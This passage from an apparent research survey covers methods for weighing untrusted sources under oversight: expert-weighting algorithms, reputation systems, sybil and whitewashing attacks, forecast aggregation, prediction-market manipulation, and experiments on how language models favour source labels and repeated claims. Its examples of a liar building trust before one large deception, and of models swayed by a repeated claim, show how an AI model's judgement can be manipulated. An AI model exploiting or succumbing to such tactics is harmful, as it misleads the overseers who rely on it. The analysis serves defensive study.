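With 16 sources and a best source that errs five times, the bound is 2.41 × (5 + 4), or at most 21 mistakes. This holds however long the sequence is and whatever the other 15 sources do. Adding hostile sources raises the bound slowly, because N enters only through its logarithm. With a million sources, of which 999,999 may be hostile, the limit is 60 mistakes if the best source still errs five times.

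If one source never errs, a harsher rule does better. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses an overseer who drops each source at its first mistake and follows the majority of the rest. Each of her mistakes eliminates at least half of the remaining sources, so she makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or four with 16 sources. But once every source has made a mistake, which usually happens quite soon, she has no sources left to follow.

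### Choosing at random

No fixed voting rule can bring the factor of 2.41 below 2. Suppose two sources always disagree, and an opponent who knows the rule arranges for the overseer to be wrong every time. The better source is then wrong at most half the time, so the overseer makes at least twice as many mistakes. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that cutting a source's weight by less than half after each mistake brings the factor close to 2.

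Randomness removes the limit. The overseer follows one source in each round, choosing it with probability proportional to its weight. When nearly half the weight is behind the right answer, a fixed vote can still be wrong every time, while a random choice is wrong only about half the time. If each mistake multiplies a source's weight by β, Charikar shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most

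(m ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1 − β)

With 16 sources and a best source that errs five times, halving a source's weight after each mistake (β = 1/2) gives at most 12.5 expected mistakes, while a gentler penalty (β = 3/4) gives at most 16.8. If the best source errs 100 times, the gentler penalty has the better bound, at 126 against 144. Harsh penalties shift weight to a good source quickly, but they also reduce its weight too much when it occasionally errs.

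Researchers usually measure performance by *regret*, the overseer's expected mistakes minus those of the best source. With a penalty suited to the number of rounds T, the regret is at most √((T/2) ln N), by a theorem of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi that *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates. For 16 sources and 1,000 rounds, that is about 37 mistakes. For 100,000 rounds it is about 372, or less than 0.4 percent of the questions. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. (Hedge is the usual name for this randomised method.)

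The guarantee holds only if the overseer learns the truth after every round, so it doesn't cover questions whose answers take a long time to emerge, such as an additive's long-run effects. It is also useful only if at least one source stays accurate. If the best of the 16 sources is wrong on 400 of 1,000 questions, the overseer may be wrong on 437, compared with about 500 for tossing a coin.

### Twenty true answers and one lie

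The bound on mistakes also counts every mistake the same, however much harm it does. Suppose an official consults eight sources about food additives. The first twenty questions concern minor ingredients. Seven honest sources each get three of these wrong, while the eighth, which belongs to a manufacturer, gets all twenty right. The next question is about an additive that would go into most of the country's bread. The honest sources all correctly report that it is harmful, but the manufacturer's source calls it safe.

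The manufacturer's source still has a weight of 1. Each honest source has a weight of 1/8, so together they have only 7/8, and the official approves the additive. Afterwards she halves the liar's weight, but it is still four times that of any honest source. The lie counts as a single mistake in the bound. The liar is even the "best source", with one mistake compared with three for each honest source, and the bound allows the official up to nine mistakes.

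*Attacks and Defences*, an online textbook chapter on trust systems, describes online sellers using the same trick. A seller earns an excellent score through many small honest sales, makes one huge sale, and disappears with the money. Cheating in simulated marketplaces and other trust systems may not require inside knowledge. Kerr and Cohen (2009) demonstrated agents that cheated successfully without knowing which trust system they faced, so keeping the method secret is a weak defence.

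Spies have used the same strategy. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how the double agent Juan Pujol García told the Germans that a convoy in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde, shortly before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942. His letter was postmarked well before the landings, but his British handlers timed it to arrive too late to help. The Germans called his latest reports "magnificent". In 1944 he helped persuade them that the main D-Day target was the area around Calais rather than Normandy. MI5 says he had also convinced them that he ran a network of twenty-eight sub-agents, so he combined a good track record with false identities. Experiments described later test whether language models misplace their trust in similar ways.

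Counting losses by size instead of counting mistakes does not solve this problem. The regret theorem allows it, but the bound then grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. Suppose a mistake about a minor ingredient carries a loss of 1 and a mistake about the bread carries a loss of 1,000. For 8 sources and 21 questions, the bound on regret is about 4,700, but the total possible loss is only 1,020, so the bound guarantees nothing here. Larger penalties would reduce the liar's weight further, but only after the official had approved the additive.

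### When the overseer can check only some answers

Most overseers won't learn the truth about every claim. In *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) studied a forecaster who sees the true answer only on request and can't ask often. They proved that the average regret per round can still shrink towards zero if the number of requests grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. This result is about the very long run, though, and a small budget of requests gives a much weaker guarantee over a realistic period.

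Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, let the overseer check before she decides. Their motivating example is an online platform that can send only a few posts to human reviewers and must judge the rest automatically. In the version closest to oversight, she can make at most k checks in T rounds and learns nothing about the other rounds. Their algorithm checks at random times and adjusts the weights after each check. With N sources, and enough checks for the theorem to apply, its regret is at most the smaller of

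2T√(2 ln N / k) and 2T² ln N / k²

For 16 sources and 1,000 questions, 100 checks guarantee only that the overseer makes at most 471 more mistakes than the best source, or about 47 per 100 questions, which is almost no guarantee. For 100,000 questions, 1,000 checks reduce the bound to 15 extra mistakes per 100 questions, and 10,000 checks reduce it to about 0.6. Checking a tenth of the questions therefore gives a strong guarantee only when there are many questions.

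These are worst-case figures, and results can be much better under ordinary conditions. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) describes a method that chooses which outcomes to look at as it goes. In simulations with 225 sources and 50,000 rounds, it looked at far fewer outcomes than a forecaster that saw them all, but its regret was only slightly higher.

If a hostile source can predict which answers the overseer will check, it can tell the truth on those and lie on the rest. Random checks prevent this, but the theorem of Russo and colleagues also requires the opponent to fix every loss in advance, without reacting to the overseer's choices. Random checks would also probably miss the bread question, since it is only one of 21. An official who can make only a few checks would do better to use some on the largest decisions, whatever her sources' records, and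 distribute the rest at random to keep the weights accurate. This only works if she can recognise a large decision beforehand and has some way to check it.

### Limiting each source's influence

If she has no such means, she can limit each source's influence on her decision. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* gives such a rule for websites that recommend books or films. Their influence limiter predicts whether a user will like an item, and updates the prediction as other people's ratings arrive. When the user later rates the item, the system works out how much each earlier rating improved or worsened the prediction, and keeps a running balance of these effects for each rater. On the next item, a rater can do no more damage than its balance allows, plus a small starting allowance of c/n.

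Each rater can therefore do at most c/n net damage, and an attacker with n false identities can do at most c in total. This bound holds whatever share of the raters is honest. Resnick and Sami also show that raters gain the most influence by rating honestly.

Resnick and Sami measure damage by prediction error, but the official could multiply each error by what is at stake. If each of the twenty minor questions has a stake of 1, the manufacturer's source can earn a balance of at most 20 from them. It could then do about 20 units of expected damage on the bread question, or 2 percent of that question's stake of 1,000. The rule also rewards only reports that improve a prediction. Pujol's convoy letter would have earned him nothing, because it arrived too late to change anyone's forecast. A source that repeats an earlier report would earn little, because the first report has already changed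 the prediction.

However, the same limits apply to honest sources. A small laboratory with a short record might have the only sound study of the bread additive, and its warning would hardly affect the decision. Resnick and Sami prove that some of this loss is unavoidable. Until a source has made many reports, no system can reliably distinguish an informed rater from one who guesses at random, so any system that limits the influence of guessers must also limit that of informed newcomers. Resnick and Sami also count only the immediate damage from each rating. An attacker could use one rating to mislead later raters or distort the calculation of later predictions, and the rule would not count the resulting errors against the attacker.

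### False identities

The influence limiter's guarantee depends on n, the number of false identities an attacker can create. Reputation systems collect feedback on participants' past behaviour and combine it into a measure of trust. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes two ways to exploit these systems when new identities are easy to create. In *whitewashing*, a participant with a bad reputation starts again under a new name. In a *sybil attack*, one participant creates many false identities and uses them to give favourable feedback.

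Weighted majority is vulnerable to whitewashing if every newcomer starts with a weight of 1, because a liar can restore its full weight by changing its name. The bound still holds, but each new name increases N. Under the influence limiter, a newcomer starts with almost no influence, so an attacker gains little by changing its name.

That protection also takes some influence away from honest sources. The information the system must discard from each genuine rater grows with log(n/c), so with c = 1, going from a thousand possible false identities to a million roughly doubles the loss. Resnick and Sami prove that if an attacker can create unlimited identities, a robust system has to discard everything genuine raters report. A new site on the open web costs almost nothing, so an overseer who gathers evidence there can't rely on past behaviour alone. She also needs something that makes identities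 scarce, such as a registration fee, a verified name or a link to people she already trusts.

### Christiano's reputation system

An overseer who can verify only a few claims may want to rely on other people's checks, but some of those people may be lying too. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) considers a large community in which most members may be malicious and the same two members rarely meet twice. In each round, a meeting between two members is proposed, either at random or by an outside system, and each can accept or refuse. If both accept, each receives a payoff, which may be negative, and reports it. A member can also be paired with a passive resource, such as a news article, and must then decide whether to rely on it.

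One of Christiano's examples shows why the problem is hard. Alice can give up 1 unit of value to do Bob a favour that is worth slightly more than 1 unit to him on average, but often worth nothing. If Bob reports that he got nothing, other users can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice never did the favour, or Bob is lying.

The system keeps a table with an entry for every pair of users, which gives the probability that they should interact. All the entries start at 1, so everyone begins by trusting everyone else. After each report, an online learning algorithm proposes two kinds of adjustment. A "join" raises the probability for pairs that seem to belong to the same group, and a "cut" lowers it for pairs that seem to belong to different groups. If J and C are the sizes of these adjustments for a pair, its probability P changes to

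P − C × P + J × (1 − P)

Small adjustments accumulate, so the table can come to represent complicated patterns of trust.

The proof applies to any group H of honest users. If H is doing much worse than it could, then joining every pair inside H and cutting the pairs that connect H to outsiders would help a lot. The learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment of this kind, so H can't keep doing that badly for long. Nobody has to know who belongs to H, and the argument works for every such group at once, so two honest groups with opposite tastes can use the same system.

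Suppose there are N users, T rounds and payoffs between −ρ and ρ. The total payoff of group H is then at most a constant times ρ(NT²)^(1/3) below what H would have earned if its members had always accepted one another and refused everyone else. If each user has had k = T/N interactions on average, and a fraction α of users belong to H, the shortfall per honest user is at most about ρk^(2/3)/α, regardless of the size of the community.

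This guarantee becomes useful only after many interactions. Set ρ and the unknown constant to 1, and suppose a tenth of the users are honest. After 1,000 interactions each, the permitted shortfall is 1,000 per honest user, which is the most a user could have earned. After a million interactions each, it is 10 percent of the most a user could have earned by then. Christiano estimated that the favour example would need tens of thousands of interactions per user, and that better bounds might reduce this to hundreds. He also proved that honest users must lose at least about ρ√k per dishonest user just to identify them. A later version with the same title (Christiano, 2016) has a stronger guarantee for users who accept or reject resources, with near-optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user. It also allows the quality of a resource to change over time.

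Unlike truth discovery, this system gets its evidence from what honest users experienced, so a large crowd of liars can't simply outvote them. But an overseer benefits only if she is one of those users and can tell whether relying on a source turned out well. The 2014 system also assumes verifiable identities and limits only the damage per dishonest user. Christiano says its bounds aren't tight enough to discourage an attacker with many false identities, and suggests newcomers could pay a deposit large enough to cover any harm they might do. Honest users can gain by understating their payoffs. The system handles one interaction at a time, and it can advise a user whether to accept a source but not which of a hundred sources is best. The shortfall grows with ρ, so one very large decision weakens this guarantee too.

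*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) applies the same approach to following the best of M sources. Users post the results of their checks on a public board, though dishonest users can post anything. For each source, the algorithm then learns which users the source predicts well for. With a million sources, a user working alone has a regret of about √(13.8k) after k decisions, ignoring constant factors. In a very large community, sharing checks reduces this to about √(2.3k) if a tenth of the users are honest, and to about √(0.05k) if 99 percent are. Pooling checks therefore helps a little even when most overseers are dishonest, and much more when most are honest.

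Christiano's *Manipulation-resistant online learning* shows that the bounds improve further if the system knows who is connected to whom and there are disproportionately few links between honest and manipulative users. An attacker can easily create a million accounts, but may find it much harder to get honest people to vouch for them.

### A short list and a few trusted facts

All of these methods learn over many rounds, so an overseer who must decide once, from a single set of reports, needs a different kind of guarantee. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) assumes that a fraction α of the data is genuine and that an adversary may have chosen the rest. If α is one half or less, no method can always find the right answer, because the adversary can make the false data look exactly like genuine data with a different average. But a method can still produce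 a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues call this *list-decodable learning*.

Suppose 1,000 laboratories report the dose at which a chemical becomes harmful. The true figure is 50 milligrams, and 200 honest laboratories report values typically within about 5 milligrams of it. Four companies each control 200 of the other laboratories, and each company's reports cluster around a different value: 10, 30, 70 or 90 milligrams. The overall average happens to be 50, but the companies could easily have moved it. An official can't tell from the reports alone which cluster is honest, so the best they can do is list all five values.

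False data that resembles genuine data can't move the answer far, and false data that differs greatly from it forms a separate cluster. If a cluster needs at least a fraction α of the data to look plausible, there is room for only about 1/α clusters, so the list can be short. The method of Charikar and colleagues extends this idea to data with many dimensions, where clusters are much harder to see. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it estimates an average to within about σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data.

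The overseer can then pick the right candidate if she also has a few data points that she knows are genuine. Charikar and colleagues call this the *semi-verified model*, and they expect about log(m) such points to be enough to choose among m candidates. In the example, one measurement from a laboratory that the official trusts would be closest to the right candidate about 95 percent of the time if its errors follow a bell curve, and the average of three measurements would almost always be closest to it. The mirror-image solutions in truth discovery are a case with only two candidates.

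This may be the most encouraging result for an overseer who can verify only a few claims. She needs only enough trusted data to choose from a short list of candidate answers, not enough to work out the answer from scratch. But the chosen answer can't be more accurate than the best candidate on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so the final answer was rough too. It describes the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data as an interesting open question.

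The trusted data must also come from the same kind of question as the one that matters. Suppose the official verifies all twenty of the manufacturer's answers about minor ingredients. Their source might always be honest, or it might lie only about bread. She would see twenty correct answers in either case, so she could not find out which is true by checking more answers about minor ingredients.

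## Forecasting records: weighting people and models by past accuracy

Forecasters have tested the use of track records more than anyone else, because events show whether their predictions were right. Researchers have compared averages that give extra weight to people with good records with plain averages of the same people's forecasts. The weighted averages are usually more accurate, provided the records are long enough.

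### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually give probabilities, so counting right and wrong answers loses much of the information in their forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

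A score is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a probability of 0.7 and reports q. Her expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

which is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. If she claimed to be certain of rain, she would expect 0.30. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper. Under that rule she would expect 0.42 for her honest answer and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so it would pay her to exaggerate. The *log score*, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper and punishes confident mistakes more severely.

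### Cooke's classical model

Experts often have to estimate things that nobody will be able to check for decades, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. In 1988, Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a way to weight such experts, now known as the classical model. The analyst adds *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers she knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For every question, each expert gives a median and a range, with a 5 percent chance that the true value falls below the range and a 5 percent chance that it falls above.

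Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. The three figures create four bins, which should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that the bins did catch on N seed questions, and p₁ to p₄ are the shares they should have caught, the analyst computes

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The informativeness score measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are by averaging Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / wₖ) over the questions, where wₖ is the share of the possible range that bin k covers. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

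Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions whose possible values run from 0 to 100, and each always gives a median of 50.

| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent range | 20 to 80 | 40 to 60 |
| True values outside the range | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Calibration | 0.55 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.0021 |

(The true values fall evenly on both sides of the median.) The bold expert's estimates are five times as informative, but the cautious expert gets sixty times the weight. Calibration scores often differ by several orders of magnitude within a panel, so one or a few experts can get nearly all the weight.

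The test assumes that the seed questions are independent. If half of them ask about food prices in different countries in the same year, one unexpected harvest can make a well-calibrated expert look badly calibrated. In simulations with dependent questions, Calleo found that a test meant to reject 5 percent of calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind may not help much. Calleo shows that, under the model's assumptions, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent questions.

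### Do the weights beat a plain average?

In an early comparison, Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used Cooke's own measure of quality and the same seed questions that had set the weights, so the result proves little.

A fairer test sets the weights on some seed questions and scores the result on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, setting the weights on every possible selection of 80 percent of the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Their combined score was on average 1.4 times that of equal weights, down from 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*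 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) added 16 studies and found an advantage in 42 of the 49.

Performance weights did better overall because they gave narrower, more informative estimates, although equal weights had better average calibration on the held-out questions (0.54 against 0.43). An official who mainly wants to avoid false confidence might reasonably prefer equal weights. For single best guesses, though, averaging the experts' medians with performance weights reduced prediction error by 43 percent compared with averaging them equally.

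Critics have used a different test, which leaves out one question at a time. Robert Clemen tried it on 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by Lin and Cheng disagreed with each other. Colson and Cooke reply that the test is biased. In their example, one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of heads and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and together they give heads a probability of 0.5. If the tester leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and their combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. Leaving out a head has the reverse effect, so the weighted forecast looks bad every time.

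The objection seems right, but the example also shows how much one answer can change the weights. The same instability appeared in an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recomputed the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received weight, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the questions used.

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite Bolger and Rowe's argument that assigning weights introduces its own uncertainty, which equal weights avoid. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that Bolger and Rowe had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform.

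Those data do show that some experts are better than others. Cooke and colleagues took each of the 49 panels and shuffled the answers among its members a thousand times. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average calibration would exceed 95 percent of the shuffled averages in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Reliability therefore seems to be a consistent property of a person, at least within one field and one sitting, but it is hard to measure from ten or fifteen answers.

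### Why short records favour equal weights

Suppose two forecasters estimate a quantity with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. A plain average of their estimates has an error variance of 0.610. The best possible weights, 0.59 and 0.41, reduce it only to 0.590. If the overseer gives the larger weight to the worse forecaster by mistake, the variance rises to 0.670. This increase is three times the reduction from assigning the weights correctly, and the ratio is the same for any two independent forecasters whose standard deviations differ. The weights therefore beat a plain average only if the overseer identifies the better forecaster more than three times in four.

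With ten past questions, an overseer would pick the more accurate source 71 percent of the time, so she would do slightly better by ignoring the record. With twenty, she would be right about 79 percent of the time, and weighting by past accuracy would start to help. If the sources' typical errors were 1 and 3, ten questions would be plenty. Records help most when some sources are much worse than others and the overseer has enough past answers to identify them.

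The same trade-off appears with AI models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) combined the answers of seven models to multiple-choice exam questions, with each model giving a probability for every option. They call their method Cooke weighting, but it uses the log score instead of calibration and informativeness. A model that typically gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on the seed questions gets four times the weight of one that gives it 0.2. They compared using a single weight per model with using a separate weight for each subject. On the harder of two exams, the single weights were more accurate with five seed questions per subject (86.5 percent against 85.9), while the subject weights were more accurate with fifty (87.4 percent against 86.8).

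With a fifth of the questions in each subject used as seeds, the panel scored 87.8 percent on that exam with subject weights and 83.8 percent with equal weights. The best single model scored 88.0 percent, so an overseer who knew which model was best would not have needed the panel. On the easier exam, the weighted panel beat the best model, 94.3 percent to 93.5.

The weights mattered much more when Zheng and Zhang added bad sources. In one test, the panel had three real models and five synthetic ones that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy on economics questions was 67 percent with equal weights, 85 percent with single weights and 89 percent with subject weights. The subject weights reflected the synthetic models' errors in economics because the seed questions included that subject. By contrast, the official in the previous section had no earlier question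 about bread that could have exposed the manufacturer's source.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known use of forecasting records comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran between 2011 and 2015. Ordinary volunteers forecast world events, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, won. Its analysts averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records and good habits, such as updating often. They then *extremised* the result, moving it away from 50 percent.

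Extremising corrects for evidence that different forecasters hold separately. Suppose two people start at even odds, see different pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent, but someone who saw both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and reach 84 percent. A common formula replaces the average p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), and a = 2 gives the right answer here. If both people had read the same article, 70 percent would already be correct and the formula would overstate the evidence. An overseer who extremised the reports of four laboratories that had all copied one study would add to the error of treating the copies as separate evidence.

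*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compares these methods with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. The market beat a simple average of people's stated probabilities. When forecasters worked in teams and the analysts applied all three adjustments, the teams beat the market. The comparison doesn't isolate how much of the gain over the simple average came from weighting by record. The market also uses records, in a way. Pavel Atanasov, one of the researchers, told Penn Today in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that a market gives skilled forecasters more influence through their earnings.

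The project also picked out its best performers as "superforecasters". Colson and Cooke describe this as giving zero weight to 98 percent of the participants.

*Contribution weights* instead measure a person's skill by how much worse the crowd's forecast becomes without them. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and it happens. The average is 0.7, with a Brier score of 0.09. Without the first person, the average is 0.6 and the score is 0.16, so her contribution is 0.07. Each of the others has a contribution of about −0.03, because the crowd would do better without them. Someone who only repeats the average of the others contributes nothing, however accurate that average is, but a copy of one good forecaster still makes a positive contribution because it moves the average towards the truth.

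### Overruling a majority without a record

Sometimes the overseer has no record of past accuracy and suspects that most people are wrong. For this case, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then picking the answer that is more popular than predicted.

Suppose 60 percent of a crowd believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 90 percent of people to agree. The other 40 percent know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 70 percent to say Philadelphia because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 82 percent. Only 60 percent choose it, so the rule picks Harrisburg.

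The rule works because more people will give an answer if it is true than if it is false. People who don't know whether it is true should predict a vote share somewhere between the two, so the true answer tends to get more votes than predicted. In tests on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote.

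However, the rule assumes that people report their predictions honestly. Suppose 80 of 100 honest people give the right answer, and the average prediction is that 75 percent will. Then six colluders join, give the wrong answer, and predict that everyone else will give the right one. The right answer now has 75.5 percent of the votes, but the average prediction for it is 76.4 percent, so the rule picks the wrong answer. A majority vote would still have picked the right one. Peer prediction, which scores sources by how their reports relate to one another, also works without an answer key, and later tests of retrieval systems use it.

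### AI forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. According to its report on the spring 2026 contest, the bots first compete on questions that the professionals don't see. The ten bots with the highest total scores form a team, which then competes against the professionals on different questions. The team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' probabilities. Each bot's record determines whether it joins the team, but all ten members count equally.

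The head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of one team's probability for the actual outcome to the other's. The bot team scored −20.0 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026, which is a statistical tie. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, meaning it gave the actual outcomes roughly 11 percent less probability than the professionals did, while the top ten gave them almost the same probability. Choosing ten bots by their records and then counting them equally improved the score by nearly 12 points over using all the bots.

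Choosing more finely among good bots made little difference. In the spring contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. None of the top ten bots was clearly better than the others over 297 questions, so even a record that long would not justify giving bots within the team very different weights.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test, although the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and extrapolated from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. The company argues that AI systems anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, even if nothing has happened to justify it. Such systems would also share the market's errors.

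### Moving a market price

If people and bots treat a market price as evidence, someone might trade just to change it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested such manipulation in 817 markets on the website Manifold. They chose at random whether to raise each price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5, or leave it alone. Other traders could profit by correcting any error in the price.

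Traders corrected the manipulated prices slowly. The gap between the raised and lowered prices started at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after sixty days. This may be because traders learn from prices, so a false price can change their beliefs as well as their bets. Manipulation was harder in markets that had more traders, more activity or a Metaculus forecast on the same question.

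These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and the researchers left out any that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move, worth about two dollars as a donation to charity. Winnings could go only to charity, but a second experiment with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. An older experiment by Colin Camerer found the opposite at racetracks, where the effect of large bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. However, Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and bettors who see race after race probably agree more closely on what the odds should be. Busy markets on familiar questions therefore seem much safer than quiet ones on unusual questions.

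### What carries over to oversight

Cooke's method fits oversight better than a forecasting tournament, because the overseer can score experts on seed questions instead of on outcomes the overseer will never see. An official could ask toxicologists about chemicals whose test results are in but not yet public, and use their scores to weight their views on the bread additive. But researchers have tested the method almost entirely by using scores on some seed questions to predict performance on others. Colson and Cooke note that the questions of real interest rarely get answers, so there is little direct evidence that experts who score well on seed questions also do well on the questions of interest.

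Most forecasters also want to be accurate. A proper score reliably rewards honesty only if the source cares about nothing but its score. Suppose a source is 90 percent confident that the additive is harmful but reports a 10 percent chance. This worsens its expected Brier score on that question from 0.09 to 0.73, but raises its average over 100 questions by only 0.0064. Nobody would notice that change, and a manufacturer would gladly accept it. The regret bounds in the previous section hold even when sources deceive, but under them too, such a lie can count as one mistake among many.

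Tournaments repeat similar questions hundreds of times, while an overseer may face a decision like the one about bread only once. She could hide seed questions, whose answers she already knows, among the real ones. If the seeds were about equally important additives, a source that lies about important additives would probably lie on some of them too. But a language model may have read any answers that are public, so the seeds would have to come from unpublished results, and few overseers have many of those.

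## Controlled tests of how models respond to source labels

An AI model that gathers evidence for an overseer usually has a label for each source, such as a web address, an agency's name or a username, but rarely has a record of how often that source has been right. Its training data also contained a lot of text about sources of that kind. Researchers test how models respond to labels by keeping a claim the same and changing who appears to have made it.

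*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an early study, gave models pairs of web paragraphs without source labels. The paragraphs in each pair gave opposite answers to a contested question, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and the study recorded which one each model's answer followed. Relevance to the question affected this far more than signs of quality did. Models followed a paragraph considerably more often if it began with "The following text is about the question" and then the question itself. Adding scientific references had no effect or made models less likely to follow the paragraph. The models saw no web addresses or publication dates, so they had little chance to use a publisher's reputation.

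### Invented sources and invented facts

A model's choice between real newspapers' accounts of real events may reflect what it learned in training about the events or the papers' politics. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by using invented sources and facts. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities from an existing dataset and altered one detail at a time, such as a birth date or headquarters location, to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible records. They attributed the records to made-up government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users (such as "@GrantedMortal7505"). Thirteen open-weight models then chose between the two answers. Each pair appeared in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

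The researchers compared the probability a model gave to an answer with and without labels:

preference = P(answer A, with labels) − P(answer A, without labels)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 without labels, and 0.70 when A is labeled as coming from an agency and B from a private person, its preference for the agency on that pair is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the unlabeled probability removes any tendency to choose answer A regardless of source.

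All 13 models preferred a record with any source to one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked both kinds of institution (government agencies and newspapers) above both kinds of individual (private people and social media users). The combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second. Every model also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Personal details had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured older people, women and people with academic titles, whereas some of the human studies that Schuster and colleagues cite found that people consider men more credible.

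The ranking stayed mostly the same when models could also answer "Can't be answered", which was the right response when neither record had a label. Even then, eight of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 10 percent.

These results show that models have a prior about kinds of source, but not how reliable a model takes each source to be. Suppose the labels move a model from 50 to 69 percent in favour of an agency's answer over a user's. The model may be treating the agency as right 90 percent of the time and the user as right 80 percent, which gives odds of 9 to 4. It may also be treating the agency as right 69 percent of the time and the user as right half the time. An overseer would need to know which, because two independent users who agree should outweigh the agency by 16 to 9 if each is right 80 percent of the time, but no number of users should outweigh it if each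 is right only half the time.

We also can't tell from the experiment whether the ranking is correct, since invented sources have no accuracy to compare it with. Schuster and colleagues point out that a general ranking can fail in particular cases. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

### When a weak source repeats itself

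Schuster and colleagues then set social media users against a government agency and gave the users' side extra support. The table shows how much each kind of support changed the models' average preference.

| Support for the social media answer | Change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| One record that names two users | 6.2 |
| Two identical records from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical records from the same user | 30.0 |

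Models still preferred the agency's answer overall when a second user was named as a source for the social media answer. But when the social media record was repeated, all 13 models favoured the social media answer, even if the same user appeared both times.

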